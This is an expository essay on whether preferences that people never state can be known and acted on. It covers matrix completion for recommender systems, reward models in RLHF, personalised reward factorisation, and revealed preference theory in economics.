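# Preferences Inferred but Never Expressed: Their Epistemic and Ethical Standing

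## What an inferred preference is, and what is in dispute

An inferred preference is one that someone attributes to a person who has not stated it. Streaming services and shops infer preferences to decide what to show. Doctors and relatives infer them when a patient cannot speak, economists infer them from what people buy, and AI companies infer them when they train a model to give the answers people would like best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y", so a preference belongs to somebody and ranks one thing against another.

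For any preference that its holder never stated, we can ask whether other people can know it and whether they may act on it or train a system on it. The answers make up the preference's standing, meaning what it entitles others to believe and do.

### One film, four grounds

Suppose a member of MovieLens, a film recommendation website, has never seen or rated a particular film. Someone could have any of four grounds for claiming that she would prefer it to the others on offer tonight.

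An expressed preference is one that a person states, in words or by a rating, a ranking or a vote on the option in question. The evidence for it is the person's own testimony, which can be wrong when she has to forecast her reaction to something she has not experienced. From March 2023 to May 2024, a film-rating site asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate films they had not seen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, compared the answers with the ratings that the same members gave later and found that the forecasts missed by 0.61 stars on average. Such testimony is also scarce. The site showed the question about three million times, and members ignored it 98.8% of the time.

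A revealed preference is one that others infer from a person's own choices. For example, she may have put a film on her watchlist and passed over the films next to it. In the simplest version of the idea, X counts as at least as good as Y for her if she chose X from a set of options that included Y. Schnabel (2020) explains that researchers on recommender systems distinguish explicit feedback, which a system collects by asking, from implicit feedback, which it collects by recording clicks, hovering and scrolling. Implicit feedback still comes entirely from her own behaviour, but she has little control over which of her clicks the system uses, and she may not know that she is giving any feedback.

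That rule ranks only the options she actually faced. If the film never appeared on her screen, her choices do not rank it. Inferring her preference from her fondness for the director's other work requires an added assumption about which films are alike. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a philosophical paper on what AI systems should aim at, raises the same difficulty: behaviour is informative about the choices people meet in ordinary life, so it tells us little about emergencies, where a mistake could matter a great deal.

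The site may conclude that she would enjoy the film because members whose past ratings resemble hers enjoyed it. This is an imputed preference, one inferred partly or wholly from other people's data, often by matrix completion (estimating the empty cells of a table of people and options from the filled ones). *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) applies a related method to wine. Its model sorts wines by region, grape and price tier, then ranks the categories each customer has never bought, using the wines' attributes and the similarities between customers. Some of the evidence in such cases comes from strangers and is applied to the customer on the claim that they are similar. Chen and colleagues list the kinds of things such data miss, for example that the trailer didn't interest her, or that a friend whose taste she trusts kept talking about the film.

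An idealised preference is one that a person would have under improved conditions, such as being better informed. For example, she might skip a film because of its poster but pick it if she knew what it was about. The philosopher Richard Arneson's definition, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires thorough deliberation with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Inferring her idealised preference therefore takes facts about the film, facts about her, and a theory of good deliberation, which she may not share. According to the encyclopedia, there is no easy way to work out a person's idealised preferences from her actual ones. An idealised preference can contradict what she chose and even what she said.

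Revealed, imputed and idealised preferences are all inferred, and in practice they overlap. A recommender's forecast of what a person will like, for example, may draw on both her own ratings and other people's. This report counts such a forecast as imputed because it depends on other people's data. The four grounds are not a ranking by accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested forecasts on pairs of films that a member later rated differently. Members' own forecasts put 72% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 64% to 67% for recommenders that the researchers had trained on the site's ratings. The difference between the members and the recommenders was too small to distinguish from chance.

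### Knowing a preference and acting on it

The epistemic standing of an inferred preference is what it entitles others to believe, and its ethical standing is what it entitles them to do. A preference can have either kind of standing without the other.

An accurate inference about what someone wants is not permission to act on it. A polling firm that can predict a citizen's vote with near certainty may publish the forecast, but it may not fill in her ballot. A neighbour who is sure, and right, that you would lend him your car still has to ask before he drives it away. More data about you would not replace your agreement. Some acts don't need agreement, and someone who buys a birthday present on a good guess has wronged nobody. The same prediction about our MovieLens member might be enough to justify putting a film at the top of her page but far from enough to justify charging her for it.

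An inaccurate inference can also be the best guide available. Whether it is depends on the alternatives, including whether anyone could have asked the person. Suppose a patient is unconscious, has left no instructions, and needs a decision within the hour. Her relatives' guess about what she would want may be poor, and so may the output of a patient preference predictor, an algorithm that estimates what an incapacitated patient would choose. But withholding treatment is also a decision, and it needs a reason as much as treating her does. MovieLens is a milder case. The site's own predictions correlated only 0.34 with members' later ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. Among the hundred films it ranked highest for a member, it ordered pairs correctly 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Members' own forecasts correlated 0.69, but the great majority ignored the question asking for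 one. For them, the realistic alternative was a better algorithm, and the recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained reached 0.54 to 0.59.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) makes a closely related distinction about the human judgments that AI developers use in training. These judgments may serve as evidence, giving developers a reason to believe something, such as that an answer is harmful, and any reason to change the system follows from that belief. Or they may carry authority, giving developers a direct reason to act because of who made them, whether or not they are correct. It is fairly easy to see how an inference could extend evidence from the cases people judged to the cases they did not. It is much less clear whether an inference can extend authority in the same way, and a good deal of the disagreement about inferred preferences is over this question.

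Some objections to acting on preferences apply whether the preferences are stated or inferred, so they cannot settle what is lost when a preference is never stated. People want things that harm them, they sometimes want others to suffer, and people who have had little often learn to want little. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* raises all three points against using revealed preferences to guide AI. These objections do show that "she would prefer it" and "it would be good for her" are separate claims. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommender systems blurs the two. The usual account is that a recommender estimates what users prefer and so recommends what is good for them, but Khosrowi and Beck say the field has no coherent theory of how preference, choice and welfare are connected.

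### Reward models and RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems, chiefly language models, when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each person prefers, and fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons. Then they have the language model produce new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model gives each answer a single number. In the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers an answer with score a to one with score b is 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), which depends only on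 the difference between the scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible.

Inference is therefore built into the method. A limited number of people compare a limited number of answers, and the reward model assigns preferences to everything else. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models, Meta collected more than a million comparisons, after which the reward model could "automate preference decisions". A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 different strings of ten words, and even if nearly all of them are nonsense, the sensible answers that nobody has compared vastly outnumber those that somebody has. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), developers use a model to supply the reward so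 that they can save the cost of asking humans so often.

The inference covers people as well as answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that labellers on one instruction-following project in 2022 agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even though the developers had screened them partly for agreement with the researchers. A model that gives each answer a single score cannot match both sides of a disagreement, so its scores will sometimes contradict what a labeller said she preferred. Most users of the finished system made no comparisons, and in some pipelines an AI model makes them in place of a person. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial learning from text, but it relies more than any other part on a claim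 about what people prefer.

The method also assumes that a preference exists to be inferred. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that RLHF treats people as choosing roughly rationally in pursuit of an underlying reward, which the developer then tries to recover. They doubt this, and argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values.

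### Four views, and where they part

Four views of inferred preferences compete. On the choice view, a preference is a pattern in what a person chooses or would choose, so finding the pattern means finding the preference. On the prediction view, one way to respect a person is to treat her the way an accurate prediction indicates she would want, even if she never said so. On the consent view, others have authority to act for a person only if she agrees, and hypothetical consent (she would have agreed if asked) is no substitute. On the construction view, many preferences do not exist until someone asks about them, because people form them while answering.

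These four views address two different questions. The choice and construction views concern what preferences are, while the prediction and consent views concern what others may do, so a person can hold one from each pair. For example, someone can consistently think that preferences are patterns in choice and that nobody may act on the pattern without permission. Some of the dispute may also be verbal. Fanciullo argues in *On Sense and Preference* that welfare economists are deadlocked because they use "preference" in two senses, one close to choice and the other close to welfare.

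The views differ partly on a factual question, whether a person with no recorded preference between two options has one to discover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that can close in exactly one way, typically because the person has not yet reflected, from gaps that could close in several ways and gaps that cannot close at all. There is a definite preference to predict only in the first case. In that case, it matters how often inferences are right for a particular individual and not just on average, whether the errors fall mostly on people with unusual tastes, and whether anyone could notice an error when there is no statement to check the inference against.

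The remaining disagreement is about value, so better measurement will not remove it. A flawless predictor would resolve most worries for a defender of the prediction view, but it would not affect the case for the consent view. Evidence that people's answers shift with the wording of a question would weaken the prediction view far more than the consent view, which requires a person's agreement but not a fixed preference behind it. The requirements for an inference may also differ between suggesting a film, choosing a treatment, training a model that millions of people will talk to, and counting a vote. Someone can consistently accept an imputed preference when suggesting a film and reject it when counting a vote.

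## How missing preferences are filled in

The best-known way to impute a preference is matrix completion, which fills in the missing entries of a table whose rows are people and whose columns are options. Candès and Recht (2008) introduce the problem in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* with the example of a survey in which many people left many questions blank. They say that in general nobody could make an educated guess at the missing answers without additional information.

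In practice the additional information is an assumption about how people's tastes relate to one another.

### One empty cell

Ann gives one film 2 stars and another film 4. Ben gives the first film 1 star and has not seen the second. In a table of their ratings, Ann's row is (2, 4) and Ben's is (1, ?).

Methods for filling in the table usually assume that it has low rank, meaning that a few shared dimensions of taste account for all the ratings. In a table of rank one, all the rows are multiples of a single row. Ben's 1 is half of Ann's 2, so his missing second rating must be half of her 4, which is 2. If we allow rank two, the rows need not be related, and the missing rating could be any number, such as 5 if Ben loved the second film.

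Another assumption, about as simple, is that people differ only in how generous they are, and films only in how good they are. Ben rated the first film one star below Ann, so he should rate the second one star below her too, at 3. Both 2 and 3 fit the three ratings we have perfectly, so we can't tell from those ratings which is right. Each prediction depends on its assumption, and only Ben's own rating of the second film would test it.

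Larger tables give researchers more evidence. A table has rank r if every row is a mixture of the same r rows, and Candès and Recht calculate that an n × n table of rank r depends on only (2n − r)r separate numbers. For 1,000 people, 1,000 films and rank 10, that is 19,900 numbers instead of a million. With enough ratings, researchers may find that a model this simple doesn't fit. They can also hide some of the known ratings and test how well the model predicts them. These tests cover only ratings that people chose to give. As their reason for expecting film ratings to have low rank, Candès and Recht say just that it is "commonly believed" that only a few factors contribute to a person's tastes.

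### Fitting people and films

Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe a model that combines both of the assumptions we tried on Ben. It has averages for generosity and quality, and a low-rank part for taste. The predicted rating of film i by person u is

r̂ᵤᵢ = μ + bᵢ + bᵤ + qᵢ · pᵤ

Here μ is the average of all ratings, bᵢ is how far film i's ratings tend to be above or below that average, and bᵤ is the same measure for person u's ratings. The last term combines two lists of perhaps 20 to 100 numbers each, qᵢ for the film and pᵤ for the person. Each number in qᵢ represents how much of some quality the film has, and the matching number in pᵤ represents how much the person likes that quality. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results gives the person's taste for this film.

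Koren and colleagues give the example of Joe, who has not rated *Titanic*. The average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than average, and Joe is a harsh critic who tends to give 0.3 less, so the averages alone predict 3.9. Suppose the model also uses two qualities, romance and spectacle. *Titanic* scores 1.0 on romance and 0.5 on spectacle, and Joe's tastes for them are −0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying each taste by the matching score and adding the results gives −0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.4, which lowers the prediction to 3.5.

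Nobody has to tell the model what the qualities are. Developers find all of the numbers together, by minimising

Σ [ (rᵤᵢ − μ − bᵢ − bᵤ − qᵢ · pᵤ)² + λ(‖qᵢ‖² + ‖pᵤ‖² + bᵢ² + bᵤ²) ]

The sum runs over every known rating, where rᵤᵢ is person u's rating of film i. The first part is the squared error of the prediction. The second part penalises large numbers in qᵢ and pᵤ. ‖qᵢ‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in qᵢ, ‖pᵤ‖² is the same for pᵤ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could match the known ratings closely by giving people extreme tastes, and would then predict new ratings badly. Developers usually choose λ by checking predictions against ratings they held back. To minimise the sum, a computer can go through the ratings one at a time, shifting the numbers slightly after each prediction to reduce the error.

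The penalty also affects predictions for people who have rated very little. It pulls bᵤ and pᵤ towards zero, and when both are zero the prediction is μ + bᵢ, the film's average, which is 4.2 stars for *Titanic*. The model therefore assigns someone who has rated nothing the average opinion of the people who rated the film.

Netflix, then a DVD rental company, made this approach famous. In 2006 it released more than 100 million ratings of more than 17,000 films by about 500,000 customers, enough to fill a little over 1% of the table. It offered $1 million to the first team that could predict a hidden set of ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. Netflix measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, which is in stars and weights large errors more heavily than small ones. Its system scored 0.9514, so the target was 0.8563. That was an improvement of less than a tenth of a star, and it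 would still leave an error of more than four-fifths of a star on a five-star scale. By 2008 Koren, Bell and Volinsky's team, working with another, had blended more than 100 sets of predictions, most of them from factor models, to improve on Netflix's system by 9.46%. After the contest, Koren and Bell wrote in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering* that matrix factorisation had become a first choice for the task.

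In Koren and colleagues' analysis of the Netflix data, the first quality separates lowbrow comedies and horror films from serious films with strong female leads, and the second separates quirky independent films from formulaic mainstream ones. These qualities look meaningful, but they may not be the real components of people's taste. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) notes that such a factorisation is not unique. We can transform everybody's numbers, make the opposite change to the items' numbers, and get exactly the same predictions. So accurate predictions are not evidence for any one account of why a person likes what she likes.

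### When the missing entries are certain to be right

Candès and Recht proved that, under certain conditions, completion recovers every missing entry exactly. Their method finds the table with the smallest nuclear norm that agrees with the observed cells. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes to the table. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Minimising the rank takes far too long for large tables, but minimising the nuclear norm is practical. In Ann and Ben's table, the nuclear norm is 5.00 with a 2 in the empty cell, 5.10 with a 1 and 5.83 with a 3, and the method returns 2.

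For most n × n tables of fairly low rank r, the method succeeds with very high probability once the number of observed cells reaches a constant times n^1.2 × r × log n. For large n, this is a small fraction of the table. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009) and *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* (Recht, 2009) lowered this number further under similar conditions.

Besides having low rank, the table must be incoherent, which means roughly that its patterns are spread over many rows and columns. Candès and Recht measure this with a coherence score. For a table with n rows and rank r, the score runs from 1, when every row has equal weight in the patterns, to n/r, when some pattern belongs to a single row. They give the example of a table of zeros with a 1 in one corner. It has rank one, but someone who saw a random 90% of the cells would see only zeros 10% of the time, and would then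 have no reason to suspect the 1. A taste that only one person has, for something nobody else cares about, is hard to infer for the same reason.

The remaining condition is that the observed cells are selected uniformly at random, and preference data usually don't meet it. People choose which films to watch and rate. Yao and Huang (2017), in *New Fairness Metrics for Recommendation that Embrace Differences*, say that most methods treat missing ratings as missing at random, although research has found that the ratings people give differ markedly from their true preferences. Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the gaps depend on the missing values, as when people skip films they expect to dislike.

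In *Adaptive Matrix Completion for the Users and the Items in Tail*, Sharma and Karypis (2019) showed that an uneven pattern of gaps makes completion less accurate even when the low-rank assumption is true. They generated artificial tables of rank 5 and rank 20, then revealed only the cells that real users had filled in on MovieLens and on Flixster, another film site. Completion was less accurate for films with few ratings. In the real MovieLens data, it was less accurate for both films and people with few ratings. About 229,000 people had filled in about 0.35% of that table, and the ratings were spread very unevenly. Films had 786 ratings on average, with a standard deviation of 3,269.

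Sharma and Karypis also describe a failure called folding. Children do not rate horror films, so the system has no low ratings to keep a child and a horror film apart, and it may place them close together and recommend the film. Records of behaviour have a similar gap. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, point out that purchases and viewing histories contain little evidence of what people dislike. Someone who never played a film may have rejected it or never noticed it. Researchers have developed corrections for such gaps, but these need assumptions about why the data are missing.

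The guarantee of exact recovery also requires every observed entry to be exactly right, but people who rate the same film twice do not always give it the same score. Candès and Recht's theorem explains how completion can work from so few entries, but it does not guarantee that any particular prediction about a real person's taste is correct.

### Completing comparisons for AI training

Developers who use RLHF face the same problem with missing comparisons. *CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) applies matrix completion to it. The paper uses a table with the same answers along both sides, where each cell holds the probability p that people prefer the row's answer to the column's. It then replaces each p with log(p / (1 − p)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, this equals the difference between the two answers' scores, so the transformed table has rank two however many answers it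 contains.

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. The method scores each of these preferences as a lead of one point, so A leads C by two points. From that lead, it infers that people would prefer A to C 88% of the time, though nobody has compared the two.

In one test, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, rank 15 answers to a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the ranking into probabilities for all 105 pairs, which gave the table the rank of two that their algorithm assumes. When they kept about 60% of the comparisons, the algorithm reconstructed the rest perfectly. The test shows that the algorithm works when its assumption holds, but not whether people's judgments fit that assumption. Since no row of the table represents a person, the method also assumes that a single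 ranking underlies everyone's comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and the risk of filtering out minority groups as noise.

More recent methods put people back in the rows. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from a table of people against pairs of a prompt and an answer. There are far too many possible answers to store a list of qualities for each one, as a film site does for films. Instead they train a model that reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer several scores, which are the same for everyone. A person's reward for the answer is a weighted sum of those scores,

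reward = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + w_B × score_B

where B is the number of shared scores and the weights w are the person's own. Bose and colleagues learn the scores and the weights together from the comparisons of one group of people. When someone new arrives, they keep the scoring model as it is and fit only her weights.

This is why a few comparisons can be enough. Suppose there are two scores, one for brevity and one for detail, and their weights add up to one. A new user compares two answers. The first is 2 points briefer and the second is 1 point more detailed, so she should prefer the first only if her weight on brevity is above 1/3. She picks the second. In another pair, the first answer is 4 points briefer and 1 point less detailed, so she should prefer it only if her weight on brevity is above 1/5. She picks the first. If her choices contained no noise, her weight on brevity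 must lie between 1/5 and 1/3, and the model can predict her preference between almost any two answers, on any subject.

Shenfeld and colleagues use the same structure in a system called PReF, which chooses its questions to suit each user. After each reply, PReF calculates the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights and asks about the pair of answers for which that uncertainty matters most. The researchers report that 10 to 20 questions are enough. In a trial with real users, the personalised answers beat the default answers of GPT-4o, the model they were adapting, in 67% of comparisons.

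The shared scores limit what a user can tell such a system. In LoRe, the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. If every shared score is higher for answer A than for answer B, the model predicts that everyone prefers A, and no choice a user makes can change that prediction. PReF allows negative weights, so it can represent someone who dislikes what a score measures. But if two answers get identical scores, PReF treats them as equally good for everybody, even someone who cares a great deal about a difference the scores miss.

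### Few comparisons, or none

Both systems did less well in later tests. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) compares them on PersonalLLM, a benchmark of simulated users. In its most diverse setting, PReF predicted 94.4% of choices correctly for users in its training data but 81.1% for new users, who supply only a few comparisons each. LoRe reached 88.6% for new users. A single reward model shared by all users did better than either, at 90.5%. The paper's own method, which also builds each person's reward from shared components but allows for uncertainty about their preferences, reached 95.1%. Shared features can evidently help with new users, though some ways of fitting the weights do worse than ignoring individual differences.

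Real people are much harder to predict. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people chose between answers from language models. Their data covered 1,287 people, with about six conversations each. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, learns a good starting point for fitting each person. In training, the system takes one person at a time, starts from a common set of weights, adjusts them using a few of that person's comparisons, and tests the result on the person's other comparisons. It then changes the common starting weights and the shared scores so that the same small adjustment would have worked better. The people it predicts worst have extra influence on these changes. After training, the system needs only a small adjustment to fit a new person.

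For new people in PRISM, this method was right 64.9% of the time, the single shared model 64.2% and LoRe 63.1%. On a second dataset, in which people chose between summaries of Reddit posts and each new person supplied 50 comparisons, this method was right 69.0% of the time, the shared model 67.8% and LoRe 68.6%. The method therefore improved on the shared model by about a percentage point in each case. Cai and colleagues attribute the small gain to the scarcity of data about each person. The results would look much the same if people mostly agreed about these answers, or if their choices were too noisy to predict, and we can't tell from the averages which explanation is right.

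Meta Reward Modeling was right about 38% of the time for the tenth of PRISM users it predicted worst, less often than a coin toss. Some of this is due to selection, since each person had only a few conversations for testing and the worst tenth will include people whose scores were low by chance.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, do without the user's comparisons. A language model reads a profile of the user and writes 64 candidate answers, and a small ranking model picks one. To train the ranker, they scored candidates by how closely the wording matched what the user had written. For a new user, the ranker needs only the profile. In three of their datasets, the task is to explain why a product or place would suit someone, and the profile is a summary prepared in advance. On the Amazon data, the ranker's choices scored 0.264 for overlap with the user's own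 text, against 0.250 for LoRe and 0.260 for PReF, both of which had labelled comparisons for each user. Another method that also used each user's labelled examples scored 0.269.

The experiment does not show that a system can learn people's preferences without asking them anything. Ma and colleagues constructed the labelled comparisons for LoRe and PReF from the same measure of overlap, not from choices users had made. When they gave each user somebody else's fitted weights or profile at the selection stage, the scores hardly changed (by at most 0.0008). Their explanation is that the language model had already been given the profile when it wrote the candidates, so the personalisation was complete before ranking began. The target throughout was text resembling what the user would write, but people often like to read things they would never write themselves. Ma and colleagues did not ask any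 users which answer they preferred.

### What completion assumes about people

All of these methods assume that each person's tastes are a different mixture of the same ingredients, which come from the people who supplied the training data. If Ben likes a film for a reason that affects nobody else's ratings, the model has no dimension for that reason. It will treat his rating as noise or attribute it to a taste that other people have.

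They also assume that tastes stay the same, at least while the data are in use. Koren and colleagues found that tastes change. A fan of psychological thrillers may be a fan of crime dramas a year later, a person's standards can drift, and someone else in the household may start using the account. Letting bᵢ, bᵤ and pᵤ change over time made their Netflix predictions noticeably more accurate, but required a long record of dated ratings. LoRe and PReF give each user one set of weights for all occasions. If a user wants brevity at work and detail at home, the model can adapt only if the shared scores already reflect that difference.

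The assumption that people's tastes differ in only a few ways is harder to judge, because the number of dimensions in a model depends on how much data its developers have. On the Netflix data, accuracy kept improving as Koren and colleagues added dimensions, up to 1,500 in their largest model. Cai and colleagues found that two shared scores did about as well as any larger number, but they had only a handful of conversations per person. Sharma and Karypis found that, in one dataset, extra dimensions improved predictions for films with many ratings and worsened them for films with few. A developer who settles on two dimensions has learned how many the data can support, but people may differ in many more ways.

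Finally, the formula produces a number for every cell, even when the person has no definite preference. Perhaps Ben would enjoy the second film with friends but be bored by it alone. No single entry would then be correct, but rank-one completion would still fill in a 2.

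## The view that preferences are patterns in choice

If the choice view is right, knowing someone's unstated preference means being able to predict what they would choose, and there is no further fact about it in their mind. Economists have worked for almost ninety years on how to predict choices from records of what people buy.

Revealed preference theory began with a 1938 paper by Paul Samuelson. Most economists then thought that nobody could measure utility, the satisfaction that goods were supposed to give people. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson wanted to remove utility from economics and rebuild the theory of demand on observable choices.

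### Testing purchases for consistency

Economists now call Samuelson's rule the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded a second, she must never buy the second when she could have afforded the first.

Suppose a shopper buys only cheese and rolls. In the first week a cheese costs $2 and a roll $1, and she buys one cheese and four rolls for $6. Two cheeses and one roll would have cost $5. In the second week a cheese costs $4 and a roll still costs $1. Now she buys two cheeses and one roll for $9, when one cheese and four rolls would have cost $8. She has chosen each bundle over the other, which breaks the rule. Indifference can't explain this if she always likes having an extra roll, because both times she could have bought the rejected bundle and another roll with the dollar left over.

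A shopper can pass this test on every pair of purchases and still choose A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a rule against such cycles. He showed that a person who obeys it buys as if she were maximising a utility function, a formula that gives better bundles higher numbers.

Samuelson and Houthakker reasoned about what a person would buy at every possible set of prices, but a real record contains only so many purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build a utility function from a finite record. For each purchase i, his method looks for a utility Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, roughly the value to her of an extra dollar at the time. For every pair of purchases, the numbers must satisfy

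Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ(cᵢⱼ − cᵢᵢ)

where cᵢⱼ is what bundle j would have cost when she bought bundle i. So if she passed over a cheaper bundle, it must have lower utility than the one she took. A dearer bundle may have higher utility, up to a limit.

For our shopper, the second bundle was $1 cheaper in the first week, so U₂ ≤ U₁ − λ₁. The first bundle was $1 cheaper in the second week, so U₁ ≤ U₂ − λ₂. Each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, so no such numbers exist. Afriat proved that such numbers exist whenever the record contains no contradiction of this kind, whether between two purchases or in a longer cycle of purchases.

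Now suppose that in the second week she had spent her $9 on one cheese and five rolls instead. In the first week that bundle would have cost $7, more than the $6 she spent, so the two purchases don't conflict. For c cheeses and r rolls, this utility function fits both:

u = the smaller of 2c + r − 6 and 4c + r − 8

In the first week, every bundle costing $6 or less scores at most 0, and the one she bought scores 0. In the second week, every bundle costing $9 or less scores at most 1, and the one she bought scores 1. So in both weeks, no bundle she could afford scores higher than the one she bought.

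The function's numbers only rank bundles. We could double or cube them all and the function would describe her equally well, so a score of 2 does not mean twice the satisfaction of a score of 1. The function also does not represent her reasons or whether cheese is good for her.

A second function, the smaller of 4c + 2r − 12 and 4c + r − 8, fits the same two purchases. The first function ranks one cheese and seven rolls above three cheeses and two rolls, by 3 to 2, while the second reverses that ranking, by 4 to 3. She has never faced that choice, and we can't tell from her record which function to use. Beck quotes the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who say that in practice their colleagues choose a family of utility functions, find the member that best fits the observed choices, and use it to infer choices from sets of options nobody has observed. The choice of family is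 an assumption, much like the choice of rank in matrix completion.

The test can also be easy to pass. If prices never change and the shopper has more to spend each week, she will pass whatever she buys, provided she spends all her money.

### The case for stopping at choice

Beck separates three things that people call revealed preference theory: the research programme of Samuelson, Houthakker and Afriat; the claim that choices are the only evidence economists should use; and the choice view itself. In economics, the choice view is about "preference" as a technical term. An economist who holds it can still use the word in its ordinary sense, as when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine and means that she likes the taste.

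*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods for inferring what people want from sequences of choices. In its largest example, a Google Maps model learned from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Other researchers inferred the preferences of Danish car buyers, who pay some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. They could not have learned this from past behaviour under other rates, because Denmark had hardly varied its car tax. These successes show that choices are good evidence about preferences, but a critic can accept that and still deny that preferences are patterns in choice.

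The argument for the stronger claim starts from how little economists know about people's minds. If preferences are patterns in choice, economists can attribute them without inferring anything about the mind, so they avoid the errors that inference could introduce. The philosopher Johanna Thoma adds that economists can then apply one theory to people who decide in very different ways, without waiting for psychologists to agree on how anyone decides. Economists also apply the theory to firms and animals, and it would be odd if they first had to establish what mental states a firm has.

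Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, also argues that the alternative is worse than it looks. Consider a woman who drinks coffee on most days because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before an important meeting to keep calm. To describe her consistently, an economist has to say that she prefers coffee-on-a-quiet-day to tea-on-a-quiet-day, and tea-before-a-meeting to coffee-before-a-meeting. On a quiet day she probably has no such thought and just drinks coffee because she likes it. The finely divided preferences that the theory requires do not match the desires people ordinarily talk about, and there is little evidence that people form them before choosing, whereas the pattern in her choices exists on any account.

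### Beliefs, feelings and causes

In the 1970s, Amartya Sen objected that a choice does not reveal the motives or feelings behind it. In the version of this objection in *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), someone watching a smoker light up can't tell whether he is enjoying a reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen concluded that we need other sources, including introspection and discussion. Defenders of the choice view can fairly reply that they claim only that the smoker will buy cigarettes, which he does, and not that they know how he feels. But this reply creates a problem for anyone who wants to act on inferred preferences, because if "he prefers to smoke" means only that he smokes, it gives no reason to offer him a cigarette.

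Other critics, among them the philosopher Daniel Hausman, point out that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Thoma's example is Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. Anyone who concludes that Sam prefers wasabi will predict her next meal badly. If preferences were simply choices, we should be able to tell what she prefers from her choice alone.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need to know some of what people believe to describe their options, but argues that they can still treat preference as a matter of behaviour. Sam thought she was choosing avocado, so we should record the option as avocado. The description should include any feature she believes an option has if that belief would change her choice. Beck objects that this brings preferences back in under another name. Believing that the paste is wasabi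 changes Sam's choice, and believing that the spoon is steel doesn't, because she cares about wasabi and not about spoons. So the features that Thoma tells us to record are the ones that Sam's preferences depend on. I think Beck is right that the two descriptions pick out the same features, but a defender of the choice view could reply that this shows that "caring" is a way of summarising what changes her choices. Either way, a system that records only clicks or purchases, and not what people thought they were getting, lacks the data that even Thoma's version requires.

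Hausman also points to preferences over things that a person never gets to choose. An employer who offers a candidate a contract would rather he accepted it, but only he can make that choice. Her preference still matters, because it is why she made the offer. The usual reply is that she would choose acceptance if it were up to her. This ties her preference to a hypothetical choice, whereas Samuelson wanted to rely on choices that people could observe.

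In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) argue against the most uncompromising version of the view, which the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended in 2008. Gul and Pesendorfer claimed that only choices can test an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that no science permanently fixes what counts as evidence, and that a theory's evidence is different from its subject. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, choices can be evidence for preferences that are real states of mind.

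Thoma's example of coffee and tea partly answers Dietrich and List, who think of preferences as states that play roughly the role desires play in everyday explanations. Beck replies on their behalf that economic theory, not everyday talk, can define that role. The preference is then whatever in the woman makes her take coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings, whether or not she is aware of it. Beck also shows why this matters for prediction. If we observe her only on quiet days, "she always prefers coffee" accurately summarizes the choices we have seen. But it is false as a claim about what produces her choices, and it wrongly predicts that she will take coffee before her next meeting.

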